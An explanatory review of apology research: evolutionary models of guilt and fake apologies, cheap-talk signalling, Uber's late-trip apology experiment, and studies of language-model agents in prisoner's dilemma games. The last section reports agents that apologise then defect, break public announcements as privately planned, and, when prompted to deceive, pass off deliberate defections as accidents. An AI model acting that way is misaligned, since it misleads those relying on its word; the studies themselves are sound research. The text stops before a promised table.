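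Guilt-prone players can keep out a few fakers more easily than they can become established among many. Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore started 10,000 populations with random mixtures of strategies and counted how many ended up guilt-prone. Games lasted 20 rounds on average. When 95% of fake apologies succeeded, guilt was most likely to evolve at a cost of 0.4, although 0.03 is enough to keep out a few fakers. When 90% succeeded, guilt was most likely to evolve at a cost of 0.2. At lower success rates, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened honest players and did little to keep fakers out.

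Rosenstock and O'Connor also added players who never forgive a defection. At low apology costs, these players helped guilt to evolve because they harmed defectors and fakers more than anyone else. At higher costs, the unforgiving players took over. They conclude that guilty apology is viable only if it costs little and people can partly read each other's emotions. The agreement model allows much larger payments, probably because the money stays within the partnership and players who refuse to apologise pay a penalty.

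Honest apologies may not need a cost if fake ones are costly enough. When Rosenstock and O'Connor raised the cost for fakers alone, guilt became more likely to evolve. By their formulas, even a perfectly convincing faker cannot invade if each fake apology costs her about 1 point, while honest apologies cost nothing. This fits recent theory, cited in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026), that a signal's honesty depends on what cheating costs and not on what honest senders give up.

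### What these players cannot do

Real exploiters would not defect in every round. Ann could cooperate most of the time and occasionally defect on purpose, which would look just like an accident. The thresholds still hold in this case. In the agreement model, Ann saves c and loses γ each time she defects on purpose, however rarely she does it. In the guilt model, a chance of being caught that is high enough to deter constant faking also deters a single fake.

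Fixed rules are a more serious limitation for players who forgive. Ben will accept a tenth apology in ten rounds as readily as the first, though at an error rate of 10% an honest player would need to apologise in all ten rounds only once in ten billion games. Players in Nottingham lost patience after two excuses in a row. A player who counted apologies could stop a constant exploiter without making the first apology costly, so these models probably exaggerate what a first apology has to cost. There is good reason to include fakers, however, because some language-model agents in *From Apology to Action* (2026) apologised and went on defecting.

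Players in the models do not need to know the error rate, since the thresholds hardly depend on it, but they do need to agree on who defected. Under private monitoring, where the two players may see different moves, compensation gives Ben a reason to report defections he never saw. A payment that goes to nobody removes that reason but wastes the money. Compensation is therefore better when both players see the same moves, but it may be worse when they don't.

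The agreement model also depends on the penalty. A player who breaks an agreement and refuses to apologise always loses 4 points, which someone has to enforce. Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that a threat or a court might do so, although Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues present apology as a way to manage without outside institutions. In the version without apologies, players who accepted agreements and then defected did well when the penalty was very low. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a later overview of this research, reports that apologies were uncommon between players who had made no commitment to each other, especially if apologising was costly.

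### Can free messages do the same?

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes from models of this kind that apology can work only if it is hard to fake, costly, or both. Another group of evolutionary models seems to contradict this, because in them cooperation survives with messages that anyone can send at no cost.

*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) models a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which players can first signal an intention to cooperate. Some players always signalled and cooperated, and some did neither. Conditional cooperators signalled and then cooperated only with others who had signalled, while liars signalled and defected. The model deducted a small amount from the earnings of conditional cooperators and liars for the extra reasoning their strategies required. When players met at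 random and earnings strongly influenced whom they copied, defection took over. When each player had a fixed place on a grid and dealt only with four neighbours, cooperation could survive. Conditional cooperators formed clusters and refused to cooperate with silent defectors, which made room for unconditional cooperators.

The result depends partly on which strategies the researchers allow. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) includes all eight strategies that are possible with two signals and two responses to each. With all eight included, cooperation survived under a wider range of conditions, partly because of an odd strategy that never signals, defects against those who do and cooperates with those who don't. In one common cycle, conditional cooperators replace silent defectors, and unconditional cooperators then replace the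 conditional ones because they avoid the reasoning cost. Players with the odd strategy exploit the unconditional cooperators, and silent defectors then exploit the players with the odd strategy.

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) added randomness to the eight-strategy model. A player who reconsiders her strategy usually compares herself with a neighbour and may copy him. With a small probability, she instead explores by picking one of the eight strategies at random. Cooperation was highest when players explored about once in 1,000 updates. Much less exploration left populations stuck in defection for long periods, and much more kept introducing strategies that broke up the clusters of cooperators. This pattern appeared on grids, small-world networks and random networks in which players had about four neighbours.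 When everyone could meet everyone, cooperation failed with or without exploration. On networks with a few highly connected players, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration and declined as exploration increased.

The randomness in this simulation represents experimentation with new strategies. The paper also calls it noise and behavioural error, but players never defect by accident when they mean to cooperate, and signals always arrive intact. Players signal before they act and do not remember earlier rounds, so nobody has a past defection to explain. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a free apology would stop retaliation after an accident.

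Cooperation is also much more profitable in these models. On the grid with all eight strategies, cooperation was high only in games where the benefit was at least about 4.3 times the cost, and the 2026 simulation covered only games in that range. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues mostly used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, and also found that free forgiveness could succeed at higher ratios.

Lying can have a cost even when the signal has none. A player who signals and defects incurs a reasoning cost that a player who always signals and cooperates avoids. In the four-strategy model without this cost, conditional cooperators survived alongside liars only if the benefit was at least 51 times the cost of cooperating. The eight-strategy model depends less on the reasoning cost, since 2% of the gain from mutual cooperation was enough to sustain fairly high cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio of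 6. Both results fit the view that the cost of deception is what matters, but they also show that this cost can be very small when players interact mainly with their neighbours.

Abolhasani and colleagues offer a different explanation of why signals can work. In their simulations, players choose among 100 signals that have different costs and no fixed meaning. How widely a signal spreads depends mainly on how much cooperation it currently attracts, and less on its cost. Some cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma even when players meet at random. But a signal that attracts cooperation also attracts exploiters, who eventually make it useless, and another signal replaces it. This turnover can sustain some cooperation in a large population of strangers, but it would do little for Ann and Ben, who need the same apology to work each time one of them slips.

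## Uber's apologies to riders who arrived late

Simulations can show which apologies would survive among exploiters, but not how people respond when a company apologizes for a late taxi. The passenger doesn't know whether the delay was due to traffic or to the company's careless estimates. In 2012, the economist Benjamin Ho published a model of apologies for situations like this. Five years later, he and three colleagues tested it on 1.5 million Uber riders.

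### Bad luck or a bad firm

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, adapt the model to a firm and a customer:

1. The firm is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. It knows which, but the customer has only an estimate, p, of the probability that it is trustworthy.
2. The customer takes a ride. How well it goes depends on the firm and on circumstances such as the weather, and she sees only the result.
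3. The firm decides whether to apologise, at a cost of κ.
4. The customer revises her estimate to b₁ if the firm apologised and to b₀ if it did not.
5. She learns how likely an alternative, such as a rival firm, is to be trustworthy. She stays if her estimate for the first firm is higher.

Let π be what the firm earns by keeping the customer, and F(b) the probability that the alternative is worse than b. The firm apologises if

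π × [F(b₁) − F(b₀)] > κ

The part in brackets is how much the apology raises the chance that she stays. If both kinds of firm apologise equally often, b₁ equals b₀ and an apology doesn't change that chance. Suppose instead that after a bad ride, trustworthy firms apologise 60% of the time and untrustworthy ones 20%. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates.

| Customer's trust after the bad ride | If the firm apologises | If it stays silent | Difference in points |
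|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 42 |
| 90% | 96% | 82% | 15 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 98% | 2 |

An apology matters most to an undecided customer. New customers are often undecided, while someone who has taken a hundred rides has mostly made up her mind, so firms should apologise more often early in a relationship. If the alternative is equally likely to be of any quality and keeping the customer is worth $10, an apology is worth $4.17 to the firm when the customer's trust is 50% and 16 cents when it is 99%. Firms should also apologise more often when they expect a long relationship, because keeping the customer is then worth more.

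None of this explains why trustworthy firms would apologise more often, since both kinds of firm will make the same choice if π and κ are the same for both. Halperin and colleagues list three differences that could lead them to choose differently. Apologising may cost a trustworthy firm less, the two kinds of firm may fail in different circumstances, or a trustworthy firm may gain more from keeping the customer. They think the last is the most likely with repeat customers, who eventually find out that a firm is untrustworthy and leave. A cooperator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has more to gain from being forgiven than an exploiter does, for much the same reason.

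### What each kind of apology costs

An apology can be hard to give even if it involves no money. In a column on the model, Ho describes five kinds, each hard for a different reason.

| Apology | What it costs |
|---|---|
| A payment or gift | The money |
| A promise not to do it again | The next failure does more damage |
| An admission of incompetence | Some of the apologiser's reputation |
| Recognition of the other person's pain | The effort of understanding the harm |
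| An excuse | Nothing, unless it comes with proof that is costly to fake |

An apology that acts as a promise is like a contract that the customer offers the firm. If the firm apologises, she forgives it but holds it to a higher standard. If it stays silent, she trusts it less but also expects less of it. Suppose that after an apology, her future business is worth $10 to the firm if the next ride goes well and nothing if it is late. Without an apology, it is worth $9 after a good ride and $5 after a late one. Apologising therefore gains the firm $1 if the next ride goes well and loses it $5 if the ride is late, so it is worthwhile only if the firm expects fewer than one in six rides to be late.

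However, the customer may not carry out her threat. Once a firm has apologised, she knows it is trustworthy and has no reason to leave after another late ride. Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement is therefore not renegotiation-proof, and suggest that emotions may make people stick to it.

An admission of incompetence can work if the firm does several kinds of job. Suppose a firm means well but is bad at getting people to the airport. If it admits this after getting a customer there late, the customer may trust its intentions and use it for trips around the city instead. A firm with bad intentions would rather admit nothing, because it wants to keep the lucrative airport trips.

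Ho first tested the model on students playing an investment game that depended on trust. If an investment failed, the player responsible could apologise. As the model predicts, players apologised more in long relationships, early in a relationship and when the partners were well matched. *Why do we apologise?*, a VoxEU column by Ho and his colleagues about the later Uber study, says his laboratory work also showed that a costly apology can signal trustworthiness and make further dealings more likely.

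Ho and Liu found evidence outside the laboratory in American state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology against the doctor in court. After states passed these laws, patients filed 16–18% fewer malpractice claims, and cases settled 19–20% faster. The laws make apologising less risky for doctors, which in the model should make each apology less convincing. The result still fits the model if fear of lawsuits had kept nearly all doctors silent, because patients can't use apologies to tell good doctors from bad ones when almost no doctors apologise.

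### The experiment

Ho (2017), in *Apologizing on Demand*, registered the Uber experiment the day before it was due to start, with plans for about 200,000 customers in each of eight groups. The experiment ran in six of Uber's largest American markets. Riders entered it when a trip with UberX, the company's standard service, arrived much later than the estimate they had seen when booking. The researchers set the threshold in each city to catch the latest 5% of trips, which usually meant a delay of 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, all riders except those in the control group received an email. The researchers then tracked what each rider did on Uber for 84 days.

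Halperin and colleagues compared riders who had arrived very late with similar riders who took identical trips but arrived on time. Without an apology, the late riders went on to spend 5–10% less with Uber. The comparison was not randomised, and the working paper gives no further details.

The emails used three wordings:

| Type of apology | Example |
|---|---|
| Basic | "Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated" |
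| Admission of fault | "We know our estimate was off" |
| Promise | "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on" |

Two groups received each wording of the apology, one with a $5 coupon for a future trip and one without. A seventh group received an email with the coupon but no apology, and the control group of 186,584 riders received nothing.

Uber's marketing department wrote the messages, and none of the wordings in the paper includes "sorry". The message admitting fault was much milder than Ho's own example, "I'm an idiot", and hardly differed from the basic apology. The researchers left out expressions of empathy, which they thought a company could not convey by email, and excuses, which were technically harder to send and might have done more harm. The experiment therefore did not test whether riders would have accepted an explanation, or a traffic record that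 backed it up.

Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, one as its chief economist. Their contract let them publish without anyone reviewing the manuscript first.

### What the coupon and the words achieved

The next table gives the estimated effect on a rider's total spending since the late trip, compared with the control group. Spending is net of discounts, so a rider who used the coupon on an $8 trip counts as having spent $3.

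| Email | 7 days | 28 days | 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.5% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% |
| Promise | −0.2% | −1.3% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% | +1.1% |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8% | +0.1% | −0.6% |

The 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for most of these estimates and about 1.5 points for the promises. For example, the effect of the coupon alone in the first week was probably between 0.3% and 2.7%. An apology without a coupon had no detectable effect in the first week, but its effect then became significantly worse. When Halperin and colleagues combined the three wordings, they found that by day 84 riders who had received only an apology were spending less than the control group.

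These effects are small compared with the loss from a late trip. If a late trip reduces spending by 5–10%, a gain of 1.5% makes up for only 15–30% of that loss. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so the effects on those who read them may have been larger. But the subject line mentioned the coupon, so some riders could have learned of it without opening the email.

The simple averages for the first week give a less clear picture than the estimates.

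| Group | Net spending | Trips | Took another trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $45.42 | 2.848 | 67.4% |
| Coupon only | $45.74 | 2.877 | 68.0% |
| Apology only | $45.75 | 2.851 | 67.2% |
| Apology and coupon | $45.65 | 2.879 | 67.9% |

Here riders spent as much after an apology as after a coupon, and the differences from the control group could all be due to chance. The coupon did bring back slightly more riders, a difference too large to be due to chance. The estimates in the earlier table come from a regression on the logarithm of spending, which gives more weight to people who spend little, so they may mainly reflect occasional riders whom the coupon brought back.

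The regression also corrects for differences between the groups. In the month before the experiment, riders in the apology-only groups had taken 1–3% fewer UberX trips than riders in the control group, a gap as large as the effects being measured. So the evidence that coupons increase trips is fairly strong, but the evidence that they increase net spending more than apologies alone depends on the statistical model.

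The coupon also cost Uber much less than $5 per apology. In the first week, riders who received only the coupon used, on average, about 30 cents more in discounts than the control group, which suggests that about 6% of them had redeemed it by then.

### Why a promise can make things worse

The promise to do better did worst, with or without a coupon. In their VoxEU column, the researchers report that by the end of the 84 days, riders who had received a promise would have spent more if Uber had not apologised, even if they had also received a coupon. *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, also lists such promises among the apologies that can be worse than nothing.

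This is what the model predicts if Uber could not keep its promise. Riders took almost three trips in the first week, a pace that would add up to about 34 trips in 84 days. If 5% of trips are very late, a rider who kept up that pace would have about an 83% chance of at least one more late trip in that time. Even a trustworthy firm would therefore break its promise to most regular customers. In the numerical example above, promising is worthwhile only if the chance of another failure is below one in six, and Uber's chance over the 84 days was far higher. Halperin and colleagues advise firms to apologise sparingly, and ideally only for failures that are unlikely to happen again soon.

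The evidence that the promise itself caused the harm is at most suggestive. In an earlier draft, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2018) note that without a coupon, the harm was twice as large after a promise as after the other apologies, but the differences between wordings were not statistically significant. Ho confirmed this in a radio interview with Stacey Vanek Smith. The basic apology contained no explicit promise, yet its effect also declined over time. Halperin and colleagues can explain this by treating every apology as an implicit promise, but then comparing the wordings no longer tests the theory.

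The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on repeated apologies. After a second late trip, a random half of the riders who had already received one apology received another. After a third late trip, half of the riders who had received two apologies received a third. The second apology made no significant difference to spending over the next seven days. A third apology without a coupon also made no significant difference, but one with a coupon significantly reduced spending and the number of trips.

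Halperin and colleagues offer the same explanation for this result. An apology suggests that the delay was due to unusual circumstances, so the rider expects better service and is more disappointed by the next delay. But this does not fully explain the difference between the two groups. Riders in both groups had already experienced three late trips and received two apologies, so Uber had broken the same promises to all of them. Only about 14% would have had a fourth late trip within a week, at the average number of trips. Unless the result was due to chance, the third email itself must have done the harm. It may have reminded riders of the earlier apologies and convinced them that the service would not improve. Players in Nottingham were also unimpressed by a second excuse in a row.

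The result also shows only that a third apology was worse than stopping after two, not that riders who received three apologies ended up thinking less of Uber than riders who received none.

### Was the coupon a signal or a discount?

In Ho's model, a payment restores trust because an untrustworthy firm would not make it. But people also buy more when something is cheaper, whatever they think of the seller. Either effect would bring riders back, so the success of the coupon does not by itself support the model.

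Halperin and colleagues tried to test whether the coupon sent after a late trip did more than an ordinary discount by looking at another Uber experiment, which sent $5 discounts to riders at random times. They included only the 27,203 riders who had had a very late trip at some point in 2017. Net spending in the following week was 8.3% lower with the randomly timed discount than with the coupon sent after a late trip. They infer that the coupon did more than an ordinary discount would have.

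The comparison is weaker than it looks, because riders could use the random discount several times within a week but the apology coupon only once in three months. Halperin and colleagues argue that this should have made the random discount more effective in the first week. That is plausible for the number of trips, but the comparison measured spending after discounts, and a rider who would have taken three trips anyway could spend $15 less. Average weekly spending was about $45, so a drop of 8.3% is less than $4 per rider. If most riders used the discount once, on a trip they would have taken anyway, that would be enough to explain the drop.

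Three experiments at Via, a rival service in which passengers share rides, provide a better comparison (Cohen, Fiszer and Kim, 2021, *Frustration-Based Promotions*). A $5 credit for the next ride made frustrated riders use Via more, and it seemed to work better than the same amount sent to riders on the anniversary of their joining. This could mean that the credit worked partly as an apology. But riders who have just had a bad experience are also more likely to be undecided about coming back, and a discount has the most influence on undecided people.

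Cohen and colleagues also refunded the fare of some frustrated riders. They expected this to work because a refund costs the company money, as a credible apology should, but neither the refund nor an apology by text message had a significant effect. If riders had cared mainly about the company's sacrifice, the refund should have helped. Unlike the refund, the credit gave riders a reason to take another ride.

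A defender of the model could argue that a credit is a better signal than a refund. If a firm makes $2 on each ride and gives a $5 credit toward the next one, it loses $3 on that ride and needs two more at full price to recover the loss. The credit therefore makes sense only if the firm expects the customer to stay. A refund costs the same whether or not she stays, so it reveals less about the firm's expectations. But the signal works only if riders see the credit this way, and neither experiment included a question about that.

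The comparison between coupons with and without an apology is the closest the Uber experiment comes to a direct test of whether riders saw the coupon as a sign of regret. Adding a basic apology made no difference in the first week, when spending rose by 1.5% in both groups. If riders did see the coupon that way, telling them it was for the late trip should have helped, unless the timing had already made this obvious.

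The model also predicts that if the coupon changes riders' beliefs, it should work best on new customers. The estimated effect of a coupon with an apology was largest for riders with at most 10 previous trips and smallest for those with more than 157, but the differences were well within the margin of error. A discount might also matter more to people who have not yet formed a habit. For apologies without a coupon, the estimated effect was smallest for the newest riders, contrary to the prediction. At Via, the credit worked for frequent and moderately frequent riders but not for infrequent ones.

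Halperin and colleagues also expected apologies to work worst after moderately late trips, because riders would blame the firm for these but blame a storm or an accident for the longest delays. As predicted, emails with both a coupon and an apology had the weakest effect after intermediate delays, and the curved relationship between delay and effect was statistically significant.

But the prediction does not follow from the paper's stated assumptions. The paper assumes that delays are normally distributed for both kinds of firm, with the same spread but a higher average for untrustworthy firms, so a longer delay is always stronger evidence against the firm. If the averages are 0 and 10 minutes and the standard deviation is 10 minutes, a 10-minute delay is 1.6 times as likely with an untrustworthy firm, and a 30-minute delay is 12 times as likely. Riders would excuse the longest delays only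 if most of them had causes that affect all firms alike. This may well be true of city traffic, but it is an extra assumption.

The coupon's value as a discount does not easily explain why a third coupon reduced trips, or why the benefit seemed to last. Spending in the table is cumulative, so if the coupon had increased it only in the first week, a gain of 1.5% would have shrunk to a little over 0.1% by day 84. The day 84 estimates for coupons without a promise were around 1%, but their margins of error include 0.1%, and riders could use the coupon at any time in those three months. On balance, the evidence shows that a coupon after a bad experience is good business, but not that it works by convincing customers that the firm is trustworthy.

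### How far the results carry over

Uber and its riders are not equal partners like Ann and Ben. A rider can punish Uber by leaving, but she cannot make it late in return and has no accidents of her own to apologise for, so there is no cycle of retaliation for an apology to stop. Uber also has millions of riders, so losing one hardly matters to it, while Ann and Ben each depend on the other for everything they earn. Finally, the driver may have caused the delay by taking a wrong turn, but Uber apologises and pays for the coupon.

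Spending is also an indirect measure of trust. In the model, a customer stays if she trusts the firm more than the alternative, so someone who has lost faith in Uber may keep using it because the bus is worse. Another customer may trust Uber but not need another ride that week. The experiment could therefore miss a change in trust, or mistake the effect of a lower price for one.

*The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009) measured forgiveness differently and found a sharply different result. In its experiment on an auction website, an apology that cost nothing worked much better than an offer of money at getting dissatisfied customers to change their rating of the seller. Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Changing a rating is almost free for a customer, whereas taking another ride costs money. The seller also offered the money in exchange for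 a better rating, which customers may have seen as a bribe, while Uber's riders could keep the coupon whatever they did.

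## Language-model agents that apologise to each other

Programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, increasingly negotiate and make decisions for people. Two of these AI agents can retaliate against each other in kind, as Ann and Ben can, whereas Uber's riders could not do so against the company. The agents have learned from human writing how an apology sounds, so they can produce a good one whatever they do next.

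*From Apology to Action*, by Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, compares language-model agents' apologies to each other with the moves that followed. It covers 8,640 short games played by four commercial models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3).

### A defection the agent did not choose

The agents never played the round they apologised for. Instead, the experimenters told them how it had gone:

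1. Both agents read the outcome of a round. One prompt, for example, states that the agent chose Option A (defection), that its opponent chose Option B (cooperation), and that their penalties were 0 and 10.
2. Each decides whether to apologise, without knowing what the other will do. An apology can have up to 30 words. Each agent also picks a reason for its decision from a list that includes remorse and repairing trust.
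3. Each sees the other's decision, message and reason.
4. Each chooses a move for the next round, and the game ends.

Both agents in each pair ran on the same model. Points were penalties, so lower scores were better. There were three versions of the payoffs.

| Version | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 each | 0, 10 | 6 each |
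| Mild | 2 each | 0, 10 | 8 each |
| Harsh | 5 each | 0, 10 | 8 each |

In the mild version, an agent that cooperates gives up 2 points and leaves its partner 8 points better off, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4. Cooperation is much less attractive in the harsh version, because defecting against a cooperator earns an agent 5 extra points instead of 2, and two agents who took turns exploiting each other would average 5 points a round, the same as if they always cooperated.

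In 480 games, the agents knew only the latest outcome. In another 7,680, they also read what had happened in the round before and who had apologised in that round. In the remaining 480, they could pay compensation.

### Which models apologised

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after a round in which they had defected, and rarely after one in which they had cooperated. In the games with an earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after its partner had exploited it. The gap was 97 points for Gemini but only 14 for Claude. Mistral instead apologised 11 points more often when it was the victim. In the games without an earlier round, Mistral apologised every time in both situations, so its apologies did not show who had done wrong.

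Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh version, where cooperating still left both agents with 5 penalty points. It was the model most affected by earlier apologies. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised the round before, but 23% of the time if only it had apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections regardless of earlier apologies.

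### What the agents did next

The table shows how often each agent cooperated after one of them had apologised, with and without an earlier round.

| Model | After exploiting its partner: apologiser | Partner | After both defected: apologiser | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

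GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising. But because they apologised after nearly every defection, a partner who knew the model would have learned little from an apology and would have had to rely on the model's habit of cooperating after a defection.

Claude's apologies were more informative. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. When the partner had exploited Mistral and the agents knew of no earlier round, both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 games.

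The partners of GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated much less often after a one-sided defection than after a mutual one. They may have been retaliating or taking advantage of a repentant opponent. They may also have been evening out the penalties, because if the offender now cooperates while the victim defects, each will have had one penalty of 0 and one of 10. Dvorak and Fehrler's equilibrium includes this kind of penance, after which both players go back to cooperating. These games ended before anyone could see whether the agents would also go back to cooperating.

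### Why paying did not separate the agents

In the compensation games, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty. This option seems to have encouraged Claude to apologise. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in all 30 games with the option, compared with 17 of 30 when it could offer only words. The table covers the apologies with compensation that followed a one-sided defection.

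| Model | Paid apologies (of 30) | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini | 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude | 14 | 3.7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral | 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Payment did not work as a separating signal for any model, because it did not distinguish the agents that went on to cooperate from those that did not. Mistral always paid and GPT-5.5 nearly always did, so there were almost no unpaid apologies for comparison. Gemini cooperated after all 8 of its paid apologies and all 22 of its unpaid ones. With Claude, both agents cooperated after 3 of 14 paid apologies and 9 of 16 unpaid ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

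The payments were also too small to deter an exploiter. An exploiter whose partner forgives it gets a penalty of 0 in the next round, instead of 6 or 8 if the partner retaliates. A payment would therefore have to exceed 6 points in the conventional version and 8 in the others, but the averages were between 3.5 and 5. (In two of the three versions they did exceed the 2 points that a defection saves, which is the threshold in the evolutionary models.)

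Even a larger payment might not have separated cooperators from exploiters. The theory assumes that cooperators can gain from forgiveness over a long future, but these games ended after one more move, and the payment did not carry over into any later score. The theory also assumes two kinds of player with different plans, and two copies of one model do not differ in that way.

The payments may still have influenced the agents who received them. Gemini's partner cooperated after all 8 paid apologies but only 4 of the 22 unpaid ones, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. A payment of 5 points, Gemini's average, leaves both sides with a penalty of 5, so the victim no longer needs to retaliate to make the penalties equal. Mistral's average payment of 3.5 left the victim with nearly twice the offender's penalty, but Mistral hardly ever forgave anyway, defecting 59 times out of 60 after its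 partner had exploited it across all the compensation games.

But this association does not show that payment caused cooperation. The agents decided when to apologise and how much to pay, so whatever led an agent to pay may also have made cooperation more likely. The partner was a copy of the payer and had read the same rules, so the two could easily have cooperated for the same reasons without either responding to the other. Ufeoshi and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest that future experiments set the payments independently and pair different models.

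The experiment also provides little evidence about accidents. The agents had not chosen the defection, and the prompts did not describe it as a mistake, so an agent could not truthfully explain why it had happened.

### Promising one thing and doing another

Some of the broken promises look more like confusion than deceit. In one game, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was defection, and then chose it. In the compensation games, after its partner had exploited it, Mistral also expressed regret and recommended that both choose Option A. It chose A in all 30 games, while its partner chose B in 21. Mistral kept its word, but it had described defection as a way to rebuild trust. In other games, the agent's choice plainly contradicted its message. For example, Claude once proposed Option B and then defected against a partner who cooperated.

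The reasons the agents gave were no better guide. When an agent had exploited its partner and named repairing trust as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's games and 23% of Mistral's. (Whether such a reason reflects how the model actually reached its decision is a separate matter.)

An agent's private plan can help distinguish a lie from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six different games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Where this share was highest, more than 90% of the broken announcements were planned, meaning that the agent's action matched its private plan but not its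 announcement. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where somebody has to volunteer for a costly task, with only 4.5% of its broken announcements planned.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) similarly finds that agents playing poker usually carry out the decision stated in their reasoning. Together, the two studies suggest that the mismatch arises mostly between what an agent decides and what it tells others, and less often between what it decides and what it does.

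A broken announcement does not always hurt anyone. In one of the six games, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements, announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98%, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 points each instead of 2.

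Honest announcements do not guarantee cooperation either. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played a repeated dining game, both began by promising cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they kept ordering the expensive meal.

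An earlier study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of one-round scenarios, and that most of the models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. This rate is a poor guide to how agents treat partners they will meet again, because the models had no future cooperation to protect. The researchers also wrote the promises, so the models were breaking commitments they had not chosen to make.

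### Messages when moves really go wrong

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) comes closer to the situation of Ann and Ben. Two agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, and 10% of their moves came out as the opposite of what they had chosen. In half of the games, they could send each other a sentence every round. The prompts made some agents benevolent and others deceptive, while neutral agents tried to earn as much as possible.

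In one game without messages, two neutral agents fell into the same alternating retaliation as Ann and Ben and ended up defecting continuously. In a game with messages, an agent said after a similar setback that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and within two rounds they were cooperating again.

Across all its games, a neutral agent returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. At those rates, an agent would take 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and between four and five with them. Communication helped end mutual defection, as it did for the students in Konstanz, but the agents were still slow to return to cooperation.

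The agents may have been slow partly because they could not give a reliable excuse. The history in their prompts listed the moves as carried out, without marking which were accidents, so an agent that had defected by accident had no record that it had meant to cooperate.

Neutral agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, and benevolent agents broke none. Deceptive agents broke 84%, and some passed off deliberate defections as accidents. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, so by the Bayes calculation, a promise from one of them slightly lowered the odds that it would cooperate. The prompt told these agents to mislead others, so the figures do not show how often a model would lie unprompted.

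### Which part of a message matters

A message could help by revealing what the partner intends, but it could also change a model's behaviour simply by adding text to its prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested both possibilities with four small open models. In total, 19,200 pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, and in half of the pairs each agent sent one sentence before every move.

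| Model | Cooperation, no messages | Cooperation, messages | Changed move between rounds, no messages | Changed move between rounds, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% | 85% | 13% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% | 95% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% | 44% | 22% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the four models, cooperation rose from 59% to 82%. But without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents alternated between cooperating and defecting every round. They did so even in a game where cooperating is always the better move, so they were probably not responding to their partner. Much of their improvement may have come from ending this alternation. The two models that did not alternate improved by only 9 and 11 percentage points, about as much as people in Nottingham did when cooperation was worth most.

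To find out what made the moves steadier, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the text just before each decision. They then calculated how likely the model was to change its move from one round to the next. The table shows by how many percentage points each text lowered that likelihood, compared with no text, across all four games. Negative numbers mean the moves became less steady.

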